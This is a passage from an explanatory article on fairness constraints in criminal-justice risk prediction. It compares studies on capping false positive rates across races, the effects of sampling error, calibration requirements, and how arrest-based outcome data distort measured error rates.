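This is 3 points better than flagging nobody, compared with 5 points before. It is also slightly better than COMPAS's 0.342, even though COMPAS wrongly flags more than six times as many of the people who do not reoffend. With the published base rate, COMPAS was ahead by about 4 points. The comparison is loose, because the two sets of people differ and Diana and colleagues tested on their training data. But it suggests that the mistake in the file makes a low cap appear to raise overall error more than it does.

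### Equal rates with a fixed number detained

Corbett-Davies and colleagues asked how much violent crime would result from making error rates equal between Black and white defendants. For 3,377 people in the Broward data, they predicted arrest for a violent crime within two years. They fitted their own logistic regression because COMPAS gives coarse scores and was not trained for Broward County. Their model ranked people by risk slightly better than COMPAS did.

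They then looked for the thresholds that would prevent the most violent crime while detaining exactly 30 percent of defendants, about the share that COMPAS gives medium or high scores. They did this with no fairness requirement and with each of three: equal false positive rates across races; statistical parity, which requires detaining the same share of each race; and conditional statistical parity, which requires equal shares only among people with a similar number of prior convictions. They repeated this on 100 random splits of the data, setting the thresholds on 70 percent of the people and measuring the results on the rest.

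| Requirement | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detained people who would otherwise go free |
|---|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal detention rates given prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

Of 1,000 defendants, each rule detains 300. The rule that equalizes false positive rates detains 42 people whom the safest rule would have released, and releases 42 riskier people instead.

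The 7 percent is a relative increase in violent crime by released defendants, not a 7-point rise in overall error. Suppose that, out of 1,000 defendants, the safest rule releases 100 who would commit a violent crime. Equalizing false positive rates would raise that number to 107. Because the number of people detained is fixed, the 7 extra misses also mean 7 extra false flags. The total is 14 more errors per 1,000 defendants, or 1.4 percentage points.

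Equalising the false positive rates while still detaining 30 percent of all defendants means lowering the rate for Black defendants from 32 percent and raising it for white defendants from 14 percent. Capping each group's rate at 14 percent would instead leave the threshold for white defendants unchanged and release some Black defendants, so the court would detain fewer than 30 percent overall. Released defendants might commit more violent crime than under equal rates, but the court would also detain fewer people who would have done no harm.

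These estimates may share the flaw that Barenstein found. Corbett-Davies and colleagues kept defendants who had either been arrested for a violent crime within two years or spent two years free without such an arrest. The same rule put too many reoffenders into ProPublica's file, and Barenstein reports the same mistake in ProPublica's file on violent crime. The Corbett-Davies data therefore probably overstate how common violent reoffending was, though the effect on a relative increase like 7 percent is less clear.

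### The argument that the cost is overstated

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, challenge the claim that fairness requirements lead to more crimes by released defendants. They tested two requirements on the Broward data. Demographic parity (also called statistical parity) requires the share of people flagged to be equal across races, while equalised odds requires both the false positive rate and the false negative rate to be equal across races. For each requirement, they trained a series of models with different weights on the training examples and compared a standard model with one adjusted for fairness.

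Their main result is that demographic parity lowered accuracy from 76 to 52.5 percent for Black people and from 82 to 78 percent for everyone else. But the dataset does not record who reoffended, so these figures appear to measure how well the models reproduced COMPAS's own risk categories.

To study actual reoffending, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used a second dataset of 6,216 people that includes Barenstein's correction, and published full counts for 1,244 of them. Their tables treat low risk as the positive prediction. The figures below reverse this, so a false positive is again a non-reoffender whom the model flagged.

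| Model | People flagged | False flags | Missed reoffenders | FPR, Black people | FPR, others | Population error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, parity test | 300 | 90 | 231 | 18% | 6% | 25.8% |
| Adjusted for demographic parity | 23 | 3 | 421 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 34.1% |
| Standard model, equalised odds test | 431 | 141 | 151 | 27% | 10% | 23.5% |
| Adjusted for equalised odds | 219 | 39 | 261 | 8% | 3% | 24.1% |
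| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 441 | 0% | 0% | 35.5% |

The model adjusted for demographic parity met the requirement by flagging almost nobody of any race, only 23 of the 1,244 people. It made just 17 fewer mistakes than flagging nobody would have. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai count the drop in false flags, from 90 to 3, as a benefit of the fairer model, but an agency could get nearly the same benefit by not using a tool.

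The model adjusted for equalised odds lowered the highest false positive rate from 27 to 8 percent, while population error rose by only 0.6 points. It would have met a cap of 8 percent, although none was imposed. It avoided 102 false flags but missed 110 more reoffenders, so the total number of mistakes hardly changed. The model did not come close to equalising both error rates, since it missed 51 percent of Black reoffenders and 72 percent of other reoffenders.

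This fits the rough calculation from the corrected base rate, in which a low cap also added little error. The result deserves some caution, though, because the models' error rates are surprisingly low compared with that of COMPAS, which was wrong about 34 percent of people in the corrected file. The two standard models also differ, although both are meant as baselines for the same 1,244 people. The one in the parity test made 29 more mistakes than the other, so comparing against it understates how much error the parity requirement adds.

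Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's main argument does not depend on these counts. They point out that the data record arrests, not crimes, and that police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct. They cite figures showing that Black people make up 29 percent of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5 percent of illegal drug users. If the measure of reoffending is biased, they argue, a model that predicts it less accurately may predict crime just as well or better.

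The argument is a reason to think the true increase in error is uncertain, but not that it is zero. In the parity test, the adjusted model made 103 more mistakes than the standard one. The two could be equally accurate about crime only if at least 52 of the 210 people whom the standard model flagged and who were later arrested had not reoffended. Unequal policing can produce such arrests, but it also leaves many offences by other people undetected. When the standard model flagged someone whose offence went undetected, the flag was right but was counted as a mistake. Correcting that count would make the adjusted model look worse by comparison.

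They argue more convincingly that judges mainly want to know whether someone will commit a violent crime, while most versions of the data count an arrest for almost any offence. In ProPublica's sample for violent crime, 652 of 4,020 people (16 percent) reoffended violently, and the selection error probably inflates that number. Many people correctly flagged for general reoffending would be false positives for violence, so failing to flag them would do less harm than the tables suggest.

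### A cap on total error when people adapt

In 2024 Diana and a different group of co-authors used the Broward data again, in work on people who change their records to get a better prediction. They capped each racial group's total error rather than its false positive rate. They used data on 7,164 people, with five features that did not include race, and tested the classifiers on the 30 percent of people held back from training. In these respects the design is stricter than the earlier experiment's.

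The researchers assumed that each person could change their features by a limited amount, and that people in the two largest groups could change theirs four times as much as people in the two smallest. They compared their own training method, which anticipates these changes, with one that ignores them and one that corrects for them only after training. With each method, they trained classifiers under 20 different caps on the worst group's error, ranging from the lowest achievable value to 0.5, with eight runs at each cap. On the Broward data, their method gave better trade-offs between population error and worst-group error than the other two.

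Loosening the cap changed the classifiers' error rates only slightly, whichever method produced them. This is plausible because even the strictest cap on total error requires a classifier that predicts well, whereas a cap of zero on false positives can be met by flagging nobody.

### PATTERN and equal meaning

The US Federal Bureau of Prisons uses a tool called PATTERN to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend after release. In *Fairness Regularized Risk Assessment Models*, Hester, Ridgeway and Labrecque (2025) studied a different requirement for PATTERN, calibration across races, which means that people with the same score have the same chance of rearrest whatever their race. They report that PATTERN's scores do not meet this requirement.

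To fix this, they refit the logistic regression with a penalty for poor calibration. They estimate how the chance of rearrest rises with the score, test whether the relationship differs by race, and add a multiple of the test statistic to the usual measure of poor fit. A larger multiple gives calibration more weight.

With the penalty alone, a model might lower a person's predicted risk because of a more serious criminal history if that narrowed the gap between races. Hester and colleagues therefore also require that predicted risk rise with a more serious history and fall with participation in rehabilitation programmes.

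The cost is measured as the change in AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Overall AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.77. It fell by 0.01 for white and Black people and by 0.02 for Hispanic people, and did not change for Native American or Asian people.

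Hester and colleagues add that forcing perfect calibration would give everyone the average rearrest rate as their score, which they describe as perfectly fair but no risk assessment at all. This resembles flagging nobody, which always meets a cap of zero on the false positive rate. However, a constant score passes their calibration test only if the groups have equal rearrest rates. If the rates differ by race, the same score goes with a higher chance of rearrest in one group than in another.

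### Why the costs are hard to compare

Each study combined a different constraint with a different measure of cost.

| Study | Constraint | Outcome predicted | Measure of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diana and colleagues, first study | Cap on each group's false positive rate | Reoffending within two years | Population error |
| Corbett-Davies and colleagues | Equal false positive rates, with 30% detained | Violent rearrest | Violent crime by released defendants |
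| Cofone and Khern-am-nuai | Equal flag rates, or equal false positive and false negative rates | Rearrest, corrected data | Accuracy and counts of both mistakes |
| Diana and colleagues, 2024 | Cap on each group's total error | Reoffending | Population error |
| Hester and colleagues | Calibration across races | Rearrest | AUC |

Only the first of these capped the false positive rate. Equality can require a developer to wrongly flag more people in the better-off group, and calibration does not limit false positives.

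Converting one measure of the trade-off into another requires more information. PATTERN's AUC, which fell by 0.01, averages over every possible threshold, while population error depends on the threshold an agency uses. Two scores with the same AUC can therefore make different numbers of mistakes at a threshold of 0.5. Converting a 7 percent increase in violent crime into points of population error requires knowing how many released defendants would have committed violent crimes without the increase.

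The starting points differ too. The 7 percent is measured from the rule that prevents as much violent crime as possible while jailing 30 percent of defendants. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai measure their accuracy losses from models that let the developer flag any number of people. Their published counts at least allow anyone to recalculate the false positive rates and the population error and compare both with flagging nobody. The equivalent for a cap would be counts for each group at each value of γ, taken from the corrected file and from people the developer had not used for training.

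## How far sampling error blurs the curve

A developer can check a cap only on people whose outcomes are already known, and the next few thousand defendants will be a different sample. A classifier can therefore meet a cap of 5 percent on past records and exceed it in use, even if the police, the courts and the population stay the same. The risk is greatest in small groups, because each group's false positive rate depends only on its own non-reoffenders.

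### How precisely a sample shows one group's rate

Suppose a classifier's true false positive rate in a group is f, meaning the rate it would have over an unlimited number of similar people. Among m non-reoffenders who played no part in training, the observed rate varies around f with a standard error of

√(f × (1 − f)/m)

With f = 0.05 and m = 50, the standard error is 0.031, more than half the rate. The classifier would wrongly flag 2.5 of the 50 people on average. But in about 8 percent of samples it would flag none, and in another 10 percent it would flag five or more, giving an observed rate of at least 10 percent.

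| Non-reoffenders in the group | Standard error when the true rate is 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.031 |
| 200 | 0.015 |
| 800 | 0.008 |
| 3,200 | 0.004 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many people. ProPublica's file has about 1,800 Black and 1,500 white non-reoffenders, enough to measure a false positive rate of 5 percent with a standard error of about half a percentage point. All other races together have only about 680 non-reoffenders, and splitting them by race and sex leaves some very small groups. Population error uses everyone, so its precision doesn't depend on the size of the smallest group. An error of 0.39 among 4,904 people has a standard error of 0.007.

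### The worst of several groups

A cap applies to the group with the highest false positive rate, and the highest of several noisy rates tends to overstate the true highest rate. Suppose an already trained classifier has a true rate of exactly 5 percent in each of six groups, and a new sample contains 50 non-reoffenders per group. The highest of the six observed rates then averages about 9 percent, and in 97 or 98 percent of such samples at least one group appears to exceed a 5 percent cap. With 500 non-reoffenders per group, the highest observed rate still averages about 6.2 percent.

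For any fixed classifier, the highest observed false positive rate among the groups overstates the worst group's true rate on average. The truly worst group's observed rate is right on average, and the highest observed rate is never lower than that and sometimes higher. The overstatement is small if one group's true rate is far above the others.

When the classifier is tuned on the same sample, the observed false positive rate instead tends to understate the true rate. Suppose a group has 50 non-reoffenders and the cap is 5 percent, so the developer may wrongly flag two of them. The developer sets the threshold at their third-highest score and flags everyone above it. The observed rate is then 4 percent, but the true rate averages 3/51, or 5.9 percent, and exceeds 5 percent in 54 percent of samples. This happens because the developer chose the lowest threshold the sample allowed, and the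 sample may have had unusually few high scores among its non-reoffenders.

| Six groups of 50 non-reoffenders | Highest observed rate | Highest true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier, new sample | about 9% on average | 5% |
| Thresholds tuned on the same sample | 4% | about 10% on average |

If the developer tunes all six thresholds this way, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one group's true rate exceeds the cap. Training under a cap carries the same risk, and this affects the in-sample COMPAS curve of Diana and colleagues.

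### A bound that covers every classifier

Diana and colleagues prove a limit on how far observed and true error rates can differ. For every classifier h in the model family and each group i, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|observed error of h in group i − true error of h in group i| ≤ C × √((log(1/δ) + d × log n_i)/n_i)

Here n_i is the number of people in the group, C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of the model family's flexibility. For linear classifiers, d is the number of features plus one. Because the bound holds for all classifiers in the family at once, it holds for whichever one the developer picks after looking at the data. For the worst of K groups, log(K/δ) replaces log(1/δ), and the size of the smallest group largely determines the bound.

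The theorem concerns total error. The same argument works for false positive rates if n_i counts only the group's non-reoffenders.

The bound shows which factors affect sampling error, but it is far too loose to certify a cap. With nine features, 1,800 non-reoffenders, 95 percent confidence and C set to 1 for illustration, it allows a difference of 21 percentage points. Reducing that to one point would take about 1.5 million non-reoffenders. A held-out sample of 1,800 measures a single classifier's rate much more precisely, because the margin of error doesn't have to hold for every classifier the developer might have chosen.

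The actual difference between error on training data and error on new data can be much smaller than the bound. Diana and colleagues withheld a quarter of a dataset of 50,790 internet connections and trained a classifier on the rest to tell attacks from normal traffic. The highest group error was 0.0022 on the training data and 0.0029 on the withheld data, a tiny absolute difference but an increase of about a third. The group with the highest error also changed, from one network protocol to another.

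### A threshold with a safety margin

A developer who wants some assurance that the true false positive rate is within the cap can aim below it, and Neyman–Pearson classification provides a way to work out how far below. The developer chooses a cap γ and a small probability δ, then sets the threshold so that the true rate exceeds γ with probability at most δ. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) introduced a procedure for this that works with any model that produces scores, from logistic regression to neural networks.

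The developer holds back m non-reoffenders, trains the model on everyone else, scores the people held back and sorts their scores from lowest to highest. One of these scores, the k-th lowest, will be the threshold. To see how often it is too low, let q be the score that exactly a share γ of all non-reoffenders exceed. The threshold breaks the cap only if it is below q, which happens only if at least k of the m scores are below q. Each score is below q with probability 1 − γ, so

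P(true FPR > γ) = Σ from j = k to m of C(m, j) × (1 − γ)^j × γ^(m − j)

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of m. The developer picks the smallest k that brings this probability down to δ, since a lower threshold catches more reoffenders.

The safest threshold on offer is the highest score, k = m, which leaves nobody in the held-back sample flagged. Its chance of breaking the cap is (1 − γ)^m. If even that is more than δ, no lower score will do, as *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out. The held-back sample must therefore satisfy

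m ≥ log δ / log(1 − γ)

To show with 95 percent confidence that a group's false positive rate meets a cap of 5 percent, the developer needs data on at least 59 non-reoffenders from that group, none of them flagged (log 0.05/log 0.95 = 58.4, rounded up). With 58, a classifier whose true rate was 5 percent would still have a 5.1 percent chance of flagging nobody. The minimum is 29 for a cap of 10 percent and 299 for a cap of 1 percent.

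With more people, the developer can allow some false positives and still have 95 percent confidence in a cap of 5 percent.

| Non-reoffenders held back | Most that may be flagged | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 200 | 4 | 2.0% |
| 500 | 16 | 3.2% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 3.8% |

The margin increases overall error. In the invented population of groups A and B, limiting the worst group's false positive rate to 3.2 percent instead of 5 percent raises the lowest possible population error from 0.377 to 0.395.

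These minimums apply to one group and one cap. A developer who wants 95 percent confidence that all six groups comply can divide δ by six, which raises the minimum to 94 non-reoffenders in each group. Someone who draws a curve at ten caps and picks one after seeing the results should likewise divide δ by ten.

If a group has only 30 non-reoffenders to hold back, the developer cannot guarantee a 5 percent cap with 95 percent confidence. The developer must either raise the cap or keep it at 5 percent and accept about 79 percent confidence. More training data makes the scores better at identifying reoffenders but does not reduce the number of people the developer has to hold back. The guarantee also assumes that future non-reoffenders come from the same population as those held back. A change in policing or in who gets assessed could make that assumption false.

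### Adding a limit on the gap between groups

Fan and colleagues' NP-EO method combines this procedure with their limit on the gap between groups. In lending, it caps the share of defaulters who are approved and limits how much the share of good borrowers refused can differ between two groups. In recidivism prediction, the equivalent would be to cap the false positive rate and limit the gap between the groups' false negative rates.

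The simpler of Fan and colleagues' two algorithms first runs the threshold procedure separately in each group, as a cap on every group's false positive rate also requires. It then raises the thresholds until the gap is small enough. Raising a threshold can only lower the capped rate, so the second step cannot push that rate back above the cap. Fan and colleagues prove that the population-wide rate exceeds its cap with probability at most δ. The guarantee for the gap is approximate, with an extra term that shrinks as the groups grow.

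A simulation study compared NP-EO with a cost-sensitive classifier, which assigns a weight to each of the two kinds of error. The weights were chosen so that the classifier just met the requirements in a large sample, and it was then trained 1,000 times on new data. With a cap of 0.10, its average rate was between 0.102 and 0.104, but it exceeded the cap in 64 to 70 percent of runs. With a cap of 0.20, it exceeded the cap in 81 to 88 percent. A method that meets a cap only on average will exceed it about half the time, and this one averaged slightly above the cap.

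The simpler NP-EO algorithm never broke the cap in these runs, but it was needlessly cautious. With a cap of 0.10 and a permitted gap of 0.10, its capped error rate averaged only 0.038, and it made the other kind of mistake 65 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the cost-sensitive classifier. The second algorithm controls the overall rate but not each group's separately. It broke the cap in 3 percent of runs, within the permitted 5 percent, and made the other kind of mistake 49 percent of the time. The simpler algorithm is still the relevant one for a cap on every group.

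Fan and colleagues also used records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, with men and women as the groups. They set the cap at 10 percent, the permitted gap at 5 percentage points, and the allowed chance of exceeding either limit at 10 percent.

| Method | Defaulters approved | Good borrowers refused | Runs over the cap | Runs over the permitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 63.3% | 5.8% | 100% | 0% |
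| Cap only | 8.8% | 70.1% | 11.6% | 45.6% |
| NP-EO, simpler version | 8.1% | 71.9% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| NP-EO, second version | 8.8% | 70.1% | 11.7% | 4.7% |

The cap raised the share of good borrowers refused from 6 to 70 percent, whereas limiting the gap between men and women added less than two points. The gap limit may have added so little because the gap was already small, at 1.7 points for the ordinary model. The second version exceeded the cap slightly more often than the permitted 10 percent. The experiment did not use criminal justice data, where differences between groups can be much larger.

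### Choosing a point and getting another

Even without a hard cap, an agency that picks a point on an estimated curve may get different errors from those shown at that point. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, analyse this for linear regression with a single model for two groups. They measure each group's error by the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. A planner decides how much weight to give each group's error, and varying the weight traces the frontier.

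The most useful result from Fallah and colleagues is that limited data can noticeably lower one group's error and raise the other's while barely changing the weighted total. A report on overall error alone could miss this. The intended model minimises the weighted total, which is nearly flat around its minimum, so a small estimation mistake has little effect on it. But that model usually doesn't minimise either group's error alone, so the same mistake can change each group's error much more. For one version of their estimator, they prove that in large samples a given group does better than intended about half the time, though both groups cannot do so at once.

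In the simulations, sampling error also shifted the result systematically towards the middle of the frontier. A planner who put nearly all the weight on one group got a model that corresponded to a more even weighting.

They also bound the distance between intended and actual group errors along the whole frontier at once, so the bound still holds if a planner looks at the fitted models before choosing one. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of each group's sample size, so too little data on either group limits the precision. It applies to squared error and does not guarantee any false positive rate, although Fallah and colleagues find similar distortions between groups in logistic regression.

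### Missing labels and shifted thresholds

Measuring a group's false positive rate also requires knowing who belongs to the group. If half the non-reoffenders have no recorded race and the gaps are random, the standard error for each racial group rises by about 40 percent. If people with no recorded race differ from the rest, the estimate is also biased, and a larger sample won't remove the bias.

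Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, ran audits on US census data covering outcomes such as income and employment. Each audit compared several ways of making a model fairer and recommended one. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels from the methods changed the recommendation 37 percent of the time. Rerunning the audit with every label present, but with a different random seed and sample of rows, changed it 54 percent of the time. Missing labels may still harm a cap, because Tomar used the full labels to measure the results, which a real agency could not do.

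One method in the comparison set separate thresholds to equalise both error rates across groups. It lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, both in the whole population and in the worst subgroup by race and sex. However, it chose its thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy (the average of the share of positives caught and the share of negatives correctly identified), while the other methods aimed for plain accuracy. Balanced accuracy fell by 5.7 points in the population and 3.2 in the worst subgroup. Much of the apparent harm to the worst subgroup therefore came from trading one kind of mistake for the other, and the method lost less predictive ability than the drop in plain accuracy suggested.

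Even with that explanation, accuracy fell by 13.3 points if both kinds of mistake count equally, as they do in population error. The balanced figure suggests that a different threshold could recover part of the loss, although the new threshold might no longer equalise the error rates.

Tomar also checked whether the loss was especially large for one subgroup. The subgroup with the largest loss typically lost 7.6 points more than the population did, but the same gap was 5.6 points between two ordinary models that differed only in their random seed. Picking the largest drop among about a dozen subgroups, half of them with no more than about 160 people, biases the result upward, just as picking the highest of several false positive rates does.

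### What to publish with a curve

Tomar proposes that audits report the worst subgroup's accuracy, which subgroup it is, how often that changes when the audit is rerun, and how many people's group is unknown. New York City already requires some of this for automated hiring tools. Audits there must cover combinations of sex and race and count the people whose demographics are unknown, but they may leave out categories with less than 2 percent of the data. Tomar's own audits excluded subgroups with fewer than 25 people in the test data, which removed about six of the 18 possible combinations of race and sex. Any excluded groups should be listed next to the curve, because there is no measurement of how well the cap protects them.

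A developer publishing a curve for a recidivism tool should give each group's counts from held-out data and an interval for its true false positive rate at every cap. The held-out data must not have been used to choose the thresholds. Two false positives among 50 people and 20 among 500 both give a rate of 4 percent, but the 95 percent interval is 0.5 to 13.7 percent for the first and about 2.5 to 6.1 percent for the second. The intervals should come from the binomial distribution, because the standard error formula gives zero when a sample has no false positives, even though the true rate could still be as high as 7 percent with none among 50.

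## What a cap on false positive rates does not capture

A group's false positive rate depends on how the tool treats people, but also on whom the police arrest, how risk varies within the group and which offences reach the record. An agency with unlimited data could therefore measure the rate exactly and still misread it. The false positive rate also leaves out the victims of reoffenders whom the tool misses.

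### More arrests, lower rate

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, describe a change in policing that would lower a group's false positive rate while arguably harming the group. If prosecutors started enforcing minor drug laws, mostly against Black people, courts would release the new defendants before trial because they pose little risk of violence. The number of people wrongly detained would stay the same, but the number of defendants who do not reoffend would grow, so the false positive rate for Black defendants would fall. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) also says that an agency can lower the rate by "arresting more innocent people and classifying them as low risk".

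In the invented population of groups A and B, the most accurate rule without a cap wrongly flags 90 of the 300 non-reoffenders in group A. Suppose police arrest another 200 people from group A, each with a 0.1 risk of reoffending. The rule flags none of them, and 180 do not reoffend. Group A's false positive rate falls from 30% to about 19%, although the rule still wrongly flags the same 90 people.

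| | Before | After 200 low-risk arrests |
|---|---|---|
| People scored in group A | 600 | 800 |
| Non-reoffenders in group A | 300 | 480 |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged in group A | 90 | 90 |
| False positive rate in group A | 30% | 19% |
| Population error, both groups | 29.2% | 26.0% |

Population error also falls, because the 200 new people add only 20 mistakes. Both measures on the trade-off curve improve, even though the rule treats everyone already in the group as before and 200 more people have an arrest record.

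Under a cap, people already in the group can end up worse off. Before the new arrests, a cap of 0.20 allowed 60 false positives in group A, so the best rule flagged everyone at 0.8 and half of the 150 people at 0.6. Afterwards, the cap allows 96, enough to flag all 150. The agency still meets its cap, but the rule now flags 75 more of the original defendants, including 30 who would not reoffend.

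Conversely, a reform that leads to fewer arrests of low-risk people raises a group's false positive rate. If police stopped arresting the 150 people in group A with a risk of 0.2, the rate's denominator would shrink by 120 non-reoffenders, and the rate without a cap would rise from 30 to 50 percent. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that agencies often adopt risk assessments as part of wider bail reforms that change which defendants come up for a decision, so a rate measured before the reform may be a poor guide to the rate afterwards.

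This problem affects comparisons of rates between places or years, but not comparisons of two rules on the same defendants, where a lower rate always means fewer false flags. An agency can also publish the number of false flags and divide it by the number of residents instead of defendants. If group A's defendants came from a community of 10,000 people, the uncapped rule would wrongly flag 9 per 1,000 residents both before and after the extra arrests.

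### Different risks, one threshold

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that, even if the mix of defendants stays the same, a much higher false positive rate in one group is weak evidence that the tool treats the groups differently. They judge equal treatment at the margin, by whether the same level of risk leads to a flag in both groups. The false positive rate also depends on how many people are far above or below that level. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. In a longer 2023 paper with the same title, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues prove that for almost every set of smooth risk distributions, the threshold that best balances costs and benefits produces unequal false positive rates.

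The main example is diabetes testing. If doctors offer a test to everyone with a risk of at least 1.5 percent, they will test 79 percent of Asian Americans who do not have diabetes and 67 percent of white Americans who do not. Diabetes is more common among Asian Americans (11 percent) than among white Americans (9 percent). Equalising these false positive rates would mean testing some white patients who have little to gain or failing to test some Asian patients who have more to gain. The comparison with criminal justice is imperfect because an unnecessary blood test is a minor burden in a programme that exists for the patient's benefit, whereas a false flag can put a person in jail for the benefit of others.

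In Broward County, police rearrested 21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants for violent offences, so the groups' estimated risks were bound to differ. The model that Corbett-Davies and Goel fitted ranked Black defendants by risk about as well as white defendants, with an AUC of 0.76 against 0.75, so worse predictions do not explain the higher false positive rate for Black defendants. Equal base rates would not necessarily remove the gap. In a 2017 simulation by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, two populations had the same average risk, but the one with more people at very high risk had the higher false positive rate.

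A tool can lower a group's false positive rate by predicting less well. Corbett-Davies and Goel merged low-risk and high-risk Black defendants into larger and larger pools and gave everyone in a pool its average risk. As the pools grew, more people fell below the 25 percent detention threshold, and the false positive rate for Black defendants fell. It matched the rate for white defendants once the AUC had dropped to 0.57, barely better than chance. The people still detained were no longer the riskiest. A cap on its own would allow this, which is another reason to minimise population error under the cap, as Diana and colleagues do.

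The positive case for a single threshold starts from costs and benefits. Detaining someone with risk p is worthwhile if p times the benefit of preventing the crime exceeds the cost of detention, so

threshold = cost of detention / benefit of preventing the crime

If preventing a crime does four times as much good as detaining a person does harm, the threshold for detention is 25 percent, and it is the same for every group if the harm and benefit are the same. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate that if 25 percent were the right threshold for Broward, equalising false positive rates would require thresholds of 17 percent for white defendants and 31 percent for Black defendants. (They print the two numbers the other way round, but their account of the consequences fits only this order.) The court would then detain some white defendants whose risk was below 25 percent and release some Black defendants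 whose risk was above it. A cap set at white defendants' existing false positive rate would avoid detaining those white defendants but raise the threshold for Black defendants above 31 percent.

A single threshold is a single standard only if a given score corresponds to the same risk of reoffending in each group. In Broward, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so one cutoff held women to a stricter standard. The principle of a single standard also doesn't determine where to set the threshold, since a court that detained every defendant would satisfy it. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) relays the objection that a model giving everyone the same classification treats similar people similarly and can still be unfair.

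Defenders of a cap can accept most of this and reply that false positives burden people who would not have reoffended, whatever the cause. Differences in risk explain why the uncapped rule has a higher false positive rate in group A than in group B, but people jailed because of a false positive still spend just as long in jail. Defenders can support a cap as a limit on the share of these people the tool may harm, without accusing the developer of discrimination.

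The argument for a cap works better for groups than for individuals. A person in group A with a risk of 0.6 gets the same flag as a person in group B with that risk, so neither is worse off because of their group. Group A's extra burden appears only in the total across its members. That total matters if families and neighbourhoods share the harm of detention, or if past discrimination helped produce the higher risks. Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that past discrimination contributed to the differences in reoffending, but they do not think altering risk scores is the way to address it.

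Cofone and Khern-am-nuai go further and deny that differences in risk explain the gap. They report that race causes higher scores in the COMPAS data and that standard models make the bias in the data worse. Since COMPAS does not use race as an input, race would have to affect scores through other information, such as past arrests. Someone who considers past arrests a legitimate sign of risk will not see that as unequal treatment, so the causal finding does not settle the dispute.

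The two positions are easier to reconcile under a cap than under a requirement of equal rates. A single threshold can always meet a cap if it is high enough, with some loss of accuracy compared with separate thresholds. It will almost never make the rates exactly equal. Corbett-Davies and colleagues themselves suggest raising the threshold for everyone to reduce mistaken detention. They also suggest collecting better data and replacing jail with community supervision, which would make each false flag less harmful.

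### Arrests in place of offences

Because the data record arrests and not offences, uneven policing changes both the numerator and the denominator of the false positive rate. An uncaught reoffender counts as a non-reoffender, so a correct flag is recorded as a false positive. If police arrest someone who has not reoffended, a false flag for that person is recorded as correct.

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people each include 400 true reoffenders. The tool flags 60 percent of the true reoffenders in both groups, but police catch more of them in one group than in the other.

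| | Heavily policed group | Lightly policed group |
|---|---|---|
| True reoffenders | 400 | 400 |
| Reoffenders whom police arrest | 300 | 200 |
| True non-reoffenders flagged, out of 600 | 150 | 120 |
| Uncaught reoffenders flagged | 60 of 100 | 120 of 200 |
| True false positive rate | 25% | 20% |
| Recorded false positive rate | 210/700 = 30% | 240/800 = 30% |

The recorded false positive rate is the same in both groups, although the tool wrongly flags a quarter more people in the heavily policed one. The recorded rate is too high in both groups because some reoffenders are not caught and count as non-reoffenders, and a tool that works at all flags reoffenders more often than other people. This error is larger where police miss more offences, so here it hides the heavily policed group's disadvantage.

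The example assumes that a flag has no effect on who gets caught. If flagged people come under closer supervision, police may catch more of those who reoffend. Suppose supervision led to the arrest of all 60 flagged reoffenders in the heavily policed group who go uncaught in the example. The group's recorded false positive rate would fall to 150/640, or 23 percent, and would appear to meet a cap of 25 percent, even though the same people were flagged. Wu and colleagues describe a similar feedback loop in predictive policing, where police send more officers to areas with recorded crime and so find more crime there.

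Corbett-Davies and Goel call errors in the recorded outcome perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair prediction. They advise predicting arrests for violence instead of arrests for any offence. They cite work by Skeem and Lowenkamp, who report that the racial make-up of people arrested for violent crime is close to what victims report about their attackers and what people say in surveys about their own offending. Another study they cite found that white offenders were somewhat more likely than Black offenders to be arrested for robbery and assault. For drug offences, the evidence suggests that Black offenders are more likely to be arrested.

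Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are more sceptical. They argue that there are reliable data only on who gets arrested, not on who commits crimes, and that no evidence shows Black people committing crimes at a significantly higher rate. The comparison with victim reports partly answers them for violent crime, where the victim often saw the offender, but it cannot help with drug offences. A cap based on violent arrests is therefore easier to defend than one based on any arrest. However, violent rearrest is less common, so few people will have a predicted risk above 0.5, and a rule that minimises population error may flag hardly anyone.

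Biased policing can also distort the inputs to a tool. If police arrest Black drug sellers more often than white ones, a Black defendant will have a longer record and a higher predicted risk than a white defendant who has made the same number of sales. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a developer can correct this by including race in the model, which can then learn to give past drug arrests less weight for Black defendants. But the correction works only if the outcome data are accurate, because a model trained to predict biased arrests will count the bias as real risk.

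### The victims of missed reoffenders

A cap reduces false flags mainly by flagging fewer people, which leaves more reoffenders unflagged. The false positive rate does not include the harm those reoffenders do to others. In the example, lowering the cap on group A from 0.30 to 0.10 removes the flags from 150 people with a risk of 0.6, of whom 60 would not have reoffended and 90 would. Population error therefore rises by 30 mistakes, but it does not measure who is harmed by them.

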